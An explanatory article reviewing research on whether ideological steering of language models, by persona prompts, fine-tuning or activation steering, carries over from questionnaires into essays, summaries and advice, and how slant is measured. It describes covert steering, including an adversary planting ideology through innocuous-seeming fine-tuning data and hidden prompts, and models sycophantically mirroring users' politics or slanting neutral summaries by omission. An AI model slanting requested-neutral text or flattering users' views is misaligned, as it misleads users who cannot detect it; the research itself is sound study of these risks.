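# Whether ideological and value steering carries into language models' essays, summaries and advice

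## What it means to steer a model, and for the steering to carry over

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Steering is any deliberate change that pushes a model toward a political or moral outlook. The profile is the outlook that steering aims at, described as a set of political positions or value priorities.

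Researchers usually check whether steering has worked by giving the model a questionnaire and seeing whether its answers move in the intended direction. But people mostly ask assistants for essays, summaries and advice, and a profile that shows up in survey answers may not show up there. Steering carries over if it changes the model's output on a task other than the one used to set or check the profile.

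### One profile and five requests

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a model an economically conservative profile that favors low taxes, light regulation, and wages set by employers and workers rather than by law. The model then receives five requests.

One is a survey item on raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same proposal in experiments where models try to change people's minds. When given the survey item, the model picks "agree" without the profile and "disagree" with it. The item is there to check that the steering worked, so this change does not count as carry-over.

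Suppose a student then asks for an essay on the minimum wage without naming a side. The steering could carry over as an essay that argues against raising it, or as one that covers both sides but gives job losses four paragraphs and workers' rents one sentence.

Suppose someone then pastes in a news report and asks for a neutral summary. The report says that a city raised its minimum wage, pay went up for 9,000 workers, some restaurants cut hours, and economists disagree about why. A summary that mentions the cut hours but not the pay rise contains no false statements, but it gives the reader only one side of the report.

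The owner of a small café asks a model what to pay a new barista, without mentioning politics. The unsteered model might compare local wages and the cost of replacing staff who leave, while the steered one might recommend the legal minimum and describe anything higher as waste. A single answer is weak evidence that the steering carried over, since many apolitical advisers would also recommend the minimum. Showing an effect would require comparing many answers with and without the profile.

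The last task is to calculate weekly pay for 30 hours at $15 an hour. The answer is $450 regardless of political views. Carry-over would be a wrong total, or a correct total followed by an unrequested remark about labour costs. A wrong total would suggest that the steering had damaged the model's general ability, which is a different problem from slant.

In all of these, the comparison is with the same model given the same request without the profile. An essay hostile to the minimum wage is not evidence of steering if the unsteered model writes the same essay. The change also need not be a new opinion, since a steered model might simply start answering a question it used to sidestep. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, distinguishes stance, the position a system takes, from engagement, whether it takes a position at all.

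Slant, meaning one-sidedness in a text, also comes in several forms, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists four. A text can treat one position as the only defensible one, use loaded contrasts or hedge only one side, leave out one side's facts, or pass moral judgments that go beyond the evidence. The student's essay could do all four at once. The summary is most likely to leave out facts, which a reader can hardly notice without going back to the original report.

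### Four ways to set a profile

The simplest method is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person with stated views. Developers often put it in the system prompt, text that precedes the conversation and that users normally do not see. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tells the model "You are [name] and a member of the current German Bundestag", then adds the politician's party, gender, year of birth and education. A persona prompt can also leave the politics implicit. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) starts from 200,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a French filmmaker with an interest in cultural diplomacy, and in a separate experiment adds the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each. A persona prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, so the steering ends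 when the prompt is removed.

Telling a model about the user can have a similar effect to telling it who to be. Fu and colleagues distinguish between an identity, which describes the user as a member of one of nine groups in the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters, and an opinion, which is a first-person argument for one side that gives no hint of who is speaking. Timoneda's setup is closer to ordinary use, with scripted users who reveal their politics in small talk and only later ask a political question. Whether this is steering depends on intent. A researcher who plants such a remark means to change the model's answers, as does a developer who feeds stored details about users into each conversation, but a café owner who happens to mention her vote does not.

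Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 economics questions and had one model answer each in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions. They then trained another model, GPT-4.1, separately on each set. For the right-leaning set, the instructions described an economist who emphasises market efficiency, and forbade any mention of parties or politicians. The developer in the invented case might well use data like this. After training, there is no instruction left to read, and the 200 answers don't show which topics the outlook should apply to.

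Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Some directions in the space of possible activations track political content. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) average the activations for each of two opposing classes, subtract one average from the other, and use the difference to shift the model's activations as it answers. This leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged, so the café owner would find no trace of the intervention in her conversation.

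### What the questionnaires contain

A questionnaire answer is a choice among fixed options. Batzner and colleagues, for instance, take statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, a German website that matches voters to parties, and require the model to reply with "Agree", "Disagree" or "Neutral". Fixed options make answers easy to count and compare. Researchers mostly use two questionnaires, one for political positions and one for values.

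The Political Compass Test is a website quiz of 62 propositions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gives "the freer the market, the freer the people" as an example, and sorts the items into six topics, from the economy to religion and sex. Respondents choose from four options between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, each running from −10 to +10. One runs from left to right on economics, and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. The Political Compass's reason for including the second axis is that left and right are "essentially a measure of economics". The profile in the invented case therefore concerns only the economic axis. If the steered model also drifted toward the authoritarian end of the social axis, that would be a change the developer never asked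 for.

Researchers have had to reconstruct the weights. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) did so by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the site, and reports that 18 propositions count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social one. Gurgurov and colleagues rely on an earlier reconstruction with 17 and 45. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic item moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social item moves the social score by 0.47. Four such reversals on economic items would move a model's economic score by more than four points, so a few answers about markets can make its politics look very different. The economic score is also noisier than the social one, and purely random answers would give it a standard deviation of about two points.

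Bernardelle and colleagues concede that forced choices miss the richness of open-ended answers, but they collected more than 260 million responses, and collecting that many essays would have been impractical. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, raises a different worry, which more computing power would not fix. Survey items look like tests, and a model may treat a recognisable test differently from a real user's request. The score would then describe only the model's behaviour on tests.

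The other instrument measures priorities. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values near each other and conflicting values opposite. Power and achievement, for example, are opposite universalism and benevolence. The usual questionnaire consists of short portraits of people. In the 40-item version described in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble each person, such as a woman who wants to be rich or one who thinks everyone deserves equal opportunities. Scoring is often relative. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a 57-item version that splits the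 ten values into 19, and scores each value against the respondent's own average, so someone who rates everything highly does not score high on every value.

Values of this sort are expected to carry over between situations, at least in people. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, writes that they "transcend specific actions and situations", which distinguishes them from attitudes, which usually concern something specific. A person who puts benevolence first should show it both in an essay and in what she pays a barista. Schwartz adds that a value influences action when it is relevant in the context and important to the person, so values should not affect the answer to 30 times 15. Whether any of this applies to a language model is an open question. If steering gives the model something like a value, its café advice should change along with its survey answer. If only the survey answer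 changes, the steering may have affected little more than how the model responds to surveys.

### Slant that somebody asked for

The persuasion experiments with the $15 proposal instruct the model to talk the user into opposing or supporting it. A one-sided argument is then requested slant, which is weak evidence of what the model would write without that instruction. Chalkidis likewise treats one-sided text in writing assistance as instruction-following, because "the user requested a sided text". When people ask for information or for the model's opinion, he treats the same shift toward their side as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

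Stance leakage is slant in a text that was supposed to be neutral, or in a task unrelated to the profile. Clear examples are the skewed news summary and café advice that follows the developer's politics.

The student's essay is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the developer set the profile. Under a persona prompt, the model is told to answer as a conservative and the student's request names no side, so a conservative essay reasonably follows its instructions. After fine-tuning or activation steering, the model has no such instruction, so the same essay would be leakage. The summary is easier to classify, even under a persona prompt, because the user explicitly asked for neutrality. The wording of a request can also make classification harder. "Why do minimum wage rises destroy jobs?" is a request for information that assumes one side's claim, and Chalkidis points to requests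 for an "opinion based summary" that don't specify whose opinion.

Official rules draw a similar but not identical line. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lets developers and users steer a model's point of view, but treats objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override and that should not "quietly drift". A US executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy, printed in the Federal Register (2025), tells developers not to build partisan judgments into outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A hidden persona prompt behind the café owner's assistant is an explicit instruction from a developer, but she neither wrote it nor can read it. The order's wording would restrict such a prompt more readily than OpenAI's rules, which generally allow developers to steer a model's point of view.

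### Mirroring the user, or holding a profile

A model can also sound conservative because it is mirroring a conservative user. Unlike an assigned profile, mirrored views should change from one user to the next.

Batzner and colleagues tested this contrast with two versions of a prompt. In one, the user introduces himself as a politician ("I am"), and in the other, the prompt tells the model that it is the politician ("You are"). They expected the user's introduction to shift the model's answers partway, with its usual leanings still visible, and the assigned identity to replace those leanings completely.

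When the user and the assigned profile agree, the model's advice doesn't show whether it is following the profile or mirroring the user. If the café owner mentions that she is a lifelong union member, advice to pay the minimum would suggest that the model is still following its profile, while more generous advice would suggest mirroring. Fu and colleagues include such conflicts by giving the model one political persona and the user another. Mirroring can also carry over to new subjects. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, the scripted user later asks about gun control, which has not come up before. A reply that moves toward the user's presumed side on guns relies on a guess about her politics as a whole.

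### Who wants carry-over

Some people want a value profile to govern everything the model does. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* draws its profiles from the questionnaires of 959 people in the United States, aiming to fit a model to an individual's priorities. Someone who pays for such an assistant could reasonably complain if it endorses her values on a survey but ignores them when she asks how to treat her staff. If she believes in paying people more than the law requires, advice that leaves out that belief is worse for her.

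Others want to confine the profile to certain tasks. A newspaper might want a conservative voice in drafts of its opinion column but not in its news summaries, since most readers of a summary will never open the full report. A company might fine-tune a model on its house view of economics but not want that view to affect the model's hiring advice. Graham and colleagues warn that practitioners could unknowingly introduce biases, and that an adversary could do so deliberately with data that passes moderation. Timoneda adds that users cannot observe how a system tailors its political answers to them, which makes it hard for them to correct for it.

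The same person may be in both positions at different times. The café owner could want her own values in advice about pay but nobody's values in a news summary. She needs to know which tasks a profile affects, so a single figure for how far it spreads would be of little use to her. If the profile didn't affect advice about pay, the buyer of a personal assistant would consider that a failure, while the company with a house view would be relieved.

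## How slant in generated text is measured

A test for carry-over has four steps. Researchers choose a set of prompts, collect several answers to each from the model with and without the profile, score every text, and compare the scores. The comparison is a subtraction, done prompt by prompt:

**shift = mean score of the steered model − mean score of the unsteered model, on the same prompt**

Averaging the shifts over all prompts gives one figure for the whole test. The scores must first be coded in the same direction, so that an essay against a minimum wage rise and an essay for deregulation both count as moves toward an economically conservative profile. Otherwise, real shifts cancel out in the average. Work on narrow fine-tuning calculates shifts by the same subtraction to see whether training on one topic changes a model's views on others.

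### A worked example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model toward that profile, then asks the original and fine-tuned versions for five essays each on the minimum wage. A scorer rates every essay from −2 (argues only for a rise) to +2 (argues only against it). In this invented example, the original model's essays score −1, −1, 0, −1 and 0, a mean of −0.6. The fine-tuned model's essays score 0, 1, 0, −1 and 1, a mean of 0.2, so the shift is 0.8.

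The steering cancelled a lean to the other side, which left the steered model's essays close to balanced. Someone who read only those essays might conclude that the profile had not affected them. Single essays are misleading too, because the second essays in the two sets differ by two points and the fourth don't differ.

On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the same steering moves the model from −4 to +2, a shift of 6. This isn't necessarily a bigger effect than the 0.8 shift in the essays, because the units differ. Dividing each shift by the length of its scale gives 20% for the essays and 30% for the questionnaire, but this assumes that a model can reach the ends of both scales equally easily. That may not be true, since a model that readily picks "strongly agree" may never write a completely one-sided essay.

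The distance between two opposite profiles is a better yardstick. The researchers prompt the unsteered model to adopt a socialist persona and then a libertarian one, run both personas through both tests, and divide each shift by the gap between the two personas.

| | Unsteered | Steered | Shift | Socialist persona | Libertarian persona | Distance | Standardised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
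| Essay score | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Economic axis | −4 | 2 | 6 | −7 | 5 | 12 | 0.50 |

The fine-tuned model moved half the distance between the personas on the questionnaire but only a quarter of the distance in its essays. By this measure, the profile is half as strong in the essays as on the questionnaire.

The two personas should come from a different steering method than the one under test. If the researchers had instead fine-tuned the model toward both profiles, and fine-tuning barely changed its essays in either direction, dividing a shift of 0.08 by a distance of 0.32 would still give 0.25. Studies should therefore report raw shifts alongside standardised ones. Researchers can also divide by the standard deviation of the unsteered model's scores, but this works badly for questionnaires. A model that picks the same option almost every time has almost no spread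 in its scores, so even a small change produces a very large standardised shift.

### IssueBench and the unsteered model

One essay prompt is not enough to measure slant, since a model may respond to quirks of its wording. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.49 million writing prompts built from messages that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations. After some crude filtering, they used GPT-4 to pick out about 32,100 that touched on politics. They grouped these by similarity, discarded some groups, including those made up of spam or very toxic requests, and drew one issue from each of the remaining 212.

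About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into 3,916 distinct templates by replacing the issue with a blank and removing any words that took a side, but keeping the typos. For example, a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the blank. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Putting every version into every template makes 2,490,576 prompts. Some of these, such as a request for a spy film about the legalization of marijuana, are probably requests that nobody has ever made.

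The team ran 1,000 of the templates on ten models and collected 25.8 million texts. A model judge gave each text one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral, mostly con, only con, or refusal. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue got the same label.

Even without a profile, every model had a default stance, which could be neutral, on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues and leaned for or against on 111 of them. Some of these leans are uncontroversial, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. But the model also wrote almost uniformly in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans. Its texts on the ethics of abortion were nearly all neutral.

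The ten models' stances were also very similar. Every pair scored below 0.03 on a measure that runs from 0 for identical patterns of stance to 1 for completely different ones. The clearest exceptions were on China's political system, which Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese models, often wrote about favourably and almost never critically.

For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered yes or no on the website iSideWith. They scored both from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The average distance between a model and Democratic voters was 0.27, compared with 0.77 for Republicans. On same-sex marriage, models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, while Republicans scored −0.24. The models were more extreme than either party on eight issues, but this scale measures consistency as much as strength. A model that leans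 only mildly in favour in every text scores close to +1.

These defaults limit how far steering can move a model. A progressive profile can hardly change essays on carbon emissions that already argue for cuts. Pushing against a default is also hard. The more often models wrote purely favourable texts about an issue under the neutral wording, the less often they wrote purely critical ones when the prompt called the issue bad (a correlation of −0.58). An average over many issues can therefore combine large shifts on some with almost none on others, so results for each issue are more informative than the average alone.

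The figures are becoming dated, because the team collected the texts in November 2024 and July 2025 and none of today's leading models is among the ten tested. The method is less dated, and it needs far fewer texts than the original run used. About 250 templates with one text per prompt gave practically the same results for each issue as 1,000 templates with five. Repeating each prompt makes very little difference when a study averages over hundreds of wordings, though it matters a great deal when there are only one or two prompts.

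### Who scores the texts

Nobody can read 25.8 million texts, so most large studies use a language model to label them. Röttger and colleagues checked their model, Llama-3.1 70B, against 500 texts that two of them had labelled by hand. Its labels matched the human ones on 387 texts (77%). Most of the errors were between "only" and "mostly", and the model almost never labelled a text in favour as one against.

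The judge did worst on texts that humans called neutral, labelling 39 of 93 as leaning one way or the other. Accuracy near neutral matters most for stance leakage, because a steered essay may be only slightly one-sided. In a later sample of 900 texts, the judge mislabelled 36 of 157 neutral texts, but it also labelled about as many slanted texts neutral, so its total count of neutral texts was almost exactly right. A judge like this is therefore much more reliable for averages than for any single essay.

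Judges, like the models under test, are also sensitive to their instructions. Llama-3.1 70B scored between 0.62 and 0.77 (1 is perfect) across eight sets of instructions for the same task, and GPT-3.5 never scored above 0.5. Newer models do better, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reaching 0.82.

A judge's own lean is harder to deal with. If a judge places every text a little too far to the left, the error cancels when the unsteered texts' score is subtracted from the steered texts' score. The error remains if the judge treats hedged progressive essays as balanced but hedged conservative ones as slanted, since steering changes how many of each there are. A judge can also share blind spots with the model it scores. For example, Llama-3.1 70B scored ten models, including itself.

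In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had GPT-5 re-score a sample of 250 prompts that a Claude model had already scored for even-handedness. The two judges disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes scored a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer only noted that the issue was complex, or when one side got a clearly better argument, while Claude gave such pairs lower scores. This disagreement is about what fairness requires and isn't evidence that either judge favours a party, but changing the judge could still change which model looks fairer.

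Judges can also confuse tone with position. The IssueBench labels depend on whether a text highlights good or bad aspects of its subject, and the subjects include the Yugoslav Wars. An accurate history of those wars would consist largely of terrible events, so it would probably count as "con" even if it expressed no view that people dispute. An essay that presents only one side's evidence can also pass as neutral because its tone is calm.

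The main alternatives to a model judge are trained classifiers, human raters and forced choices. A trained stance classifier is a smaller model trained on texts that people have labelled. It takes little compute to run and normally gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a model judge may not (the IssueBench judge ran with randomness on). But a classifier may learn to associate certain words with certain labels, and then fail on a new issue or an unusual format, such as a rap.

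Researchers check the other scorers against human ratings, but human raters have political views too, and agreement between them can make the method look more reliable than it is. The two IssueBench annotators disagreed on only 14 of 500 texts. Röttger and colleagues attribute this partly to clear guidelines, which some of the annotators had helped to write. Readers from opposing parties who had no guidelines would probably disagree far more often about whether an essay on abortion is neutral.

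Forced choices, such as questionnaire answers, don't need a judge to score them. This removes scoring errors, but the format may elicit an opinion that the model would never express in an essay.

Refusals complicate every scoring method. Suppose the unsteered model declines half of the requests for an essay on abortion and the steered model declines none. If researchers drop the refusals, they compare the steered model's essays on all the requests with the unsteered model's essays on only the half it accepted. If they score refusals as neutral, the steered model's greater willingness to answer looks like a change of opinion. Reporting the refusal rate separately avoids both problems. Summaries need their own measures because they can slant by omission without taking a stance that a judge could label.

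### Asking for both sides

All of these scores depend on someone deciding where neutral lies. Paired prompts partly avoid this by making the same request from opposite political sides and comparing the two answers. If a model writes a detailed case for raising the minimum wage and three vague sentences against it, the pair is uneven, whatever the right policy is. To measure the effect of steering, a researcher would subtract the gap between the two answers without the profile from the gap with it.

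Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of this kind that the company runs before each model launch. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still included the evaluation.

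OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with about 500 prompts. Each topic has five questions, which run from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
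- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

This separates faults that a single stance score would combine. For example, amplifying the user's slant is similar to the mirroring that researchers need to distinguish from an assigned profile.

OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

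Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. That may partly reflect the questions, because among the five versions, the liberal and conservative ones differ in more than political side. On immigration, the charged liberal question is critical of "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one asks why the military isn't making the border safer, so they call for different facts as well as different sympathies.

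OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about things like recipes and code, and the company attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The rate among political answers alone would be more useful here.

Both companies used their own models to judge their own models, and neither tested a deliberately steered one. Paired prompts can also miss slant, because a steered model could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one side when a request doesn't name one. A test for carry-over therefore needs neutral prompts as well as paired ones.

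### Why the Political Compass Test is a weak yardstick

The standardised comparison in the worked example depends on a meaningful questionnaire score, which is hard to get from the Political Compass Test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* found that models' answers flip when researchers force them to pick an option, and change again with small rewordings or when the models can answer freely. So the same model can get different scores without any steering.

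Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, examined what affects a model's score on the test. They fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets each, two for each of four tasks such as summarization and question answering. For every task, one dataset was full of political text and the other was meant to be politically neutral. They then gave the test to the original and fine-tuned models, using ten wordings of the instructions and varying settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's output. This produced 2,693 completed tests out of a planned 2,880. The researchers discarded the rest because some fine-tuned models had failed to answer some of the questions.

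The settings made little difference. The wording of the instructions significantly affected scores on both axes in all four models, and so did fine-tuning, except on the economic axis of one model. But whether the training text was political made no clear difference. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, neutral text significantly moved the social score in 15 cases and political text in 13. On the economic axis, both kinds of text significantly moved the score in 11 cases. Kamal and colleagues found similar results with 8 Values, another popular political test. They argue that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so if a model's score changes after training on them, the test may not be measuring political views at all.

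The result is limited to four small models. Counting significant shifts also does not show whether political and neutral text moved the models in the same direction or by the same amount. The researchers chose the political datasets for their subject matter, not to instil a profile, so one-sided training data could well have a distinct effect.

Even so, the study undermines a common design, in which researchers fine-tune a model toward a profile, give it the questionnaire, and compare it with the original model. Some of the difference may come from fine-tuning itself. A fairer baseline is a model given the same amount of training on neutral text, such as the balanced economics answers that Graham and colleagues wrote. In the worked example, suppose that neutral training alone moved the questionnaire score by four points and did not move the essays. Only two of the six points would then come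 from the profile, and the standardised shift on the questionnaire would fall from 0.50 to about 0.17, which is smaller than the essays' shift of 0.25.

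## Essays and open answers when a profile is given in the prompt

A persona prompt affects a text one fragment at a time. The model gives every possible next fragment a probability, which depends on the persona prompt, the user's request and whatever the model has already written. For a text made up of the fragments w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on:

**P(text | profile, request) = P(w₁ | profile, request) × P(w₂ | profile, request, w₁) × P(w₃ | profile, request, w₁, w₂) × …**

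The model predicts each token of an essay with the profile in its context, so the profile can influence the last sentence as directly as the first. The profile also affects later text indirectly, because an opening that attacks minimum wages makes a second paragraph against them more likely.

A profile can change a model's questionnaire answers a lot while barely changing its essays. A questionnaire answer is often a single word, and if researchers record only the most likely option, a profile that raises the probability of "disagree" from 49% to 51% flips the recorded answer. The same two-point shift would barely change an essay with ten places where the model could mention either job losses or higher pay.

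The model's response also depends on whether it treats the instruction as covering the task. It could take "You are a free-market economist" as a role for the whole conversation or as background for questions about economics, depending on its training and the wording of the request. A survey item about taxes clearly falls under the instruction, but a request to tidy up somebody else's letter may not.

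### How far prompts move questionnaires

Detailed personas in the prompt move questionnaire answers very far. For *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words each, covering four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, rated 70 political statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

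The choice of persona explained 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% on an axis from progress to tradition. The choice of model explained less than 3% on either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers picked personas to span the whole range. The model figure is more informative, because it would have been higher if a model had resisted the personas. Models also hedged less, choosing "neutral" 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time under the most radical left-wing one.

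The profile also changed the models' positions on subjects the prompt didn't mention. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas with positions on economics and government power but none on tradition and progress. Each model's score on that third axis varied by 32 to 62 points out of 100 across the four personas. The persona that combined free markets with a strong state moved every model to the traditional side. Some of this effect may come from the questionnaire, whose items can overlap between axes. Still, a developer who wants only an economic profile should check the model's social views too.

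Shorter prompts and older models gave much weaker results. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. System prompts that asked for a "left" or "right" position barely moved most of the models, including GPT-4.1. Spelling out positions on nine issues, from gun control to health care, made little difference. Since even these more detailed prompts had little effect, the contrast with the 12 personas probably has more to do with the models than with the prompts. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted clearly even with the short labels.

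Examples worked better than descriptions. Most models moved on the economic axis when the researchers put four answered political questions before the test question, and more examples moved them further. This method, called few-shot prompting, shows a model examples without training it on them.

But when Bianchi and colleagues checked these results by reversing the questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom, most models shifted in the wrong direction. This could happen if the left-wing prompts simply made "yes" more common, although the researchers had balanced the example answers to prevent that. Only the GPT-5 models and the small Gemma 2 still shifted as intended. Even in those models, the average probability of "yes" changed much less than the number of questions where "yes" was the most likely answer, as would be expected if many of the recorded reversals came from small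 changes in probability.

### From multiple choice to open text

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices may exaggerate how steerable a model is. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats directly, though it put political cues in the question instead of assigning a persona. Its dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics apply to only one or two of the countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. The control questions come from national election surveys.

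The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and three closed ones. They changed three things:

- **Contested wording:** the same question mentions either "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants".
- **Loaded premises:** a question about immigration first brings up either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth.
- **User biographies:** the question stays the same, but the prompt describes the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education.

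Three model judges scored the open texts on the same five-point scale as the multiple-choice answers. On a sample of 200 texts, their median score correlated at 0.85 with the consensus of human raters. The table gives the lowest and highest shift, in points, between the version that favours the "pro" side (such as support for immigration) and the version that favours the other side.

| Change to the question | Open-weight, multiple choice | Open-weight, open text | Closed, multiple choice | Closed, open text |
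|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested wording | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Loaded premise | 0.37 to 1.26 | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

Averaged over all ten models and both formats, wording moved answers by 0.74 points and premises moved them by 1.14. Wording had more effect in multiple choice than in open text for nine of the ten models, while premises had more effect in open text for eight. The premise result needs some caution, because a reply to a question about pressure on hospitals will naturally discuss that pressure, and a judge may score this as a change of stance when the model has mostly stayed on the subject.

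Changing only the wording moved a model to the other side of an issue in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones, with open text and multiple choice weighted equally. Among the open-weight models, reversals were much less common in open text (9.8%) than in multiple choice (24.0%). The open-text figure depends heavily on the judge, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% when only one of the three judges does the scoring. The 4.2% average describes none of the three closed models well, because nearly all their multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in fewer than 1%.

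For the open-weight models, multiple-choice and open-text scores had a correlation of 0.58, so multiple-choice scores account for about a third of the variance in open-text scores. A questionnaire can therefore be used for screening, for example to find topics where a model probably leans one way and then test those with essays. It can't reliably predict an individual text, because predicting the open-text score from the multiple-choice score would cut the typical error by only about a fifth compared with guessing the average every time.

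Answers in the two formats were on the same side in 70.6% of cases, which is also weaker agreement than it appears. If answers in each format were on the pro side 70% of the time and the two were otherwise unrelated, they would still match 58% of the time. More importantly for steering, both figures compare the model's positions, not how much a profile shifts them. A model could lean the same way in both formats on most topics and still respond to a profile in only one of them.

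### When the profile belongs to the user

Stated ideology had by far the largest effect of anything in the biographies, while race, gender, age and education made little difference. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models and was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of this comparison because it gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones.

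The biographies describe the person asking, so this result shows mirroring of the user rather than the effect of an assigned profile. The questions were all multiple choice, so the result may not extend to open text.

Timoneda's study includes open answers from 7,500 conversations with six systems. On an abortion scale where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position more often with strongly conservative users (35% of answers) than with everyone else (about 3%). When the conversations moved on to gun control, only Grok 4.3's answers followed the politics users had revealed when discussing abortion.

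How much the systems adapted their answers to the user depended on the topic. All six shifted toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but on climate change, four of them gave sceptics almost exactly the same answers as everyone else.

### Texts written under an assigned profile

Early studies of steered writing mostly named the viewpoint in the request itself. He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion. The default prompt was along the lines of "Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet", and the steered version asked for a tweet "from a liberal/conservative viewpoint". Because the steered prompt asked for the slant, the results show how well models could write in a partisan voice on request.

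The researchers measured tone instead of position. They used classifiers to estimate how much each set of tweets expressed qualities such as anger, optimism, care and loyalty. They then compared the mix with that of real tweets by liberals and conservatives. Steering had an effect in most models trained to follow instructions, and almost none in base models, which have only learned to continue text. On COVID-19, eight of the 12 instruction-tuned models came closer to the tone of the group they were imitating.

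Even so, nearly every model's tweets remained further from both groups than the groups were from each other. On COVID-19, all the instruction-tuned models also stayed closer in tone to liberals than to conservatives, even when writing as conservatives. The study's models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now very old, so these limits may not apply to current models. The distinction between tone and position still matters, because a model can argue for the assigned side in a tone that few people on that side would use.

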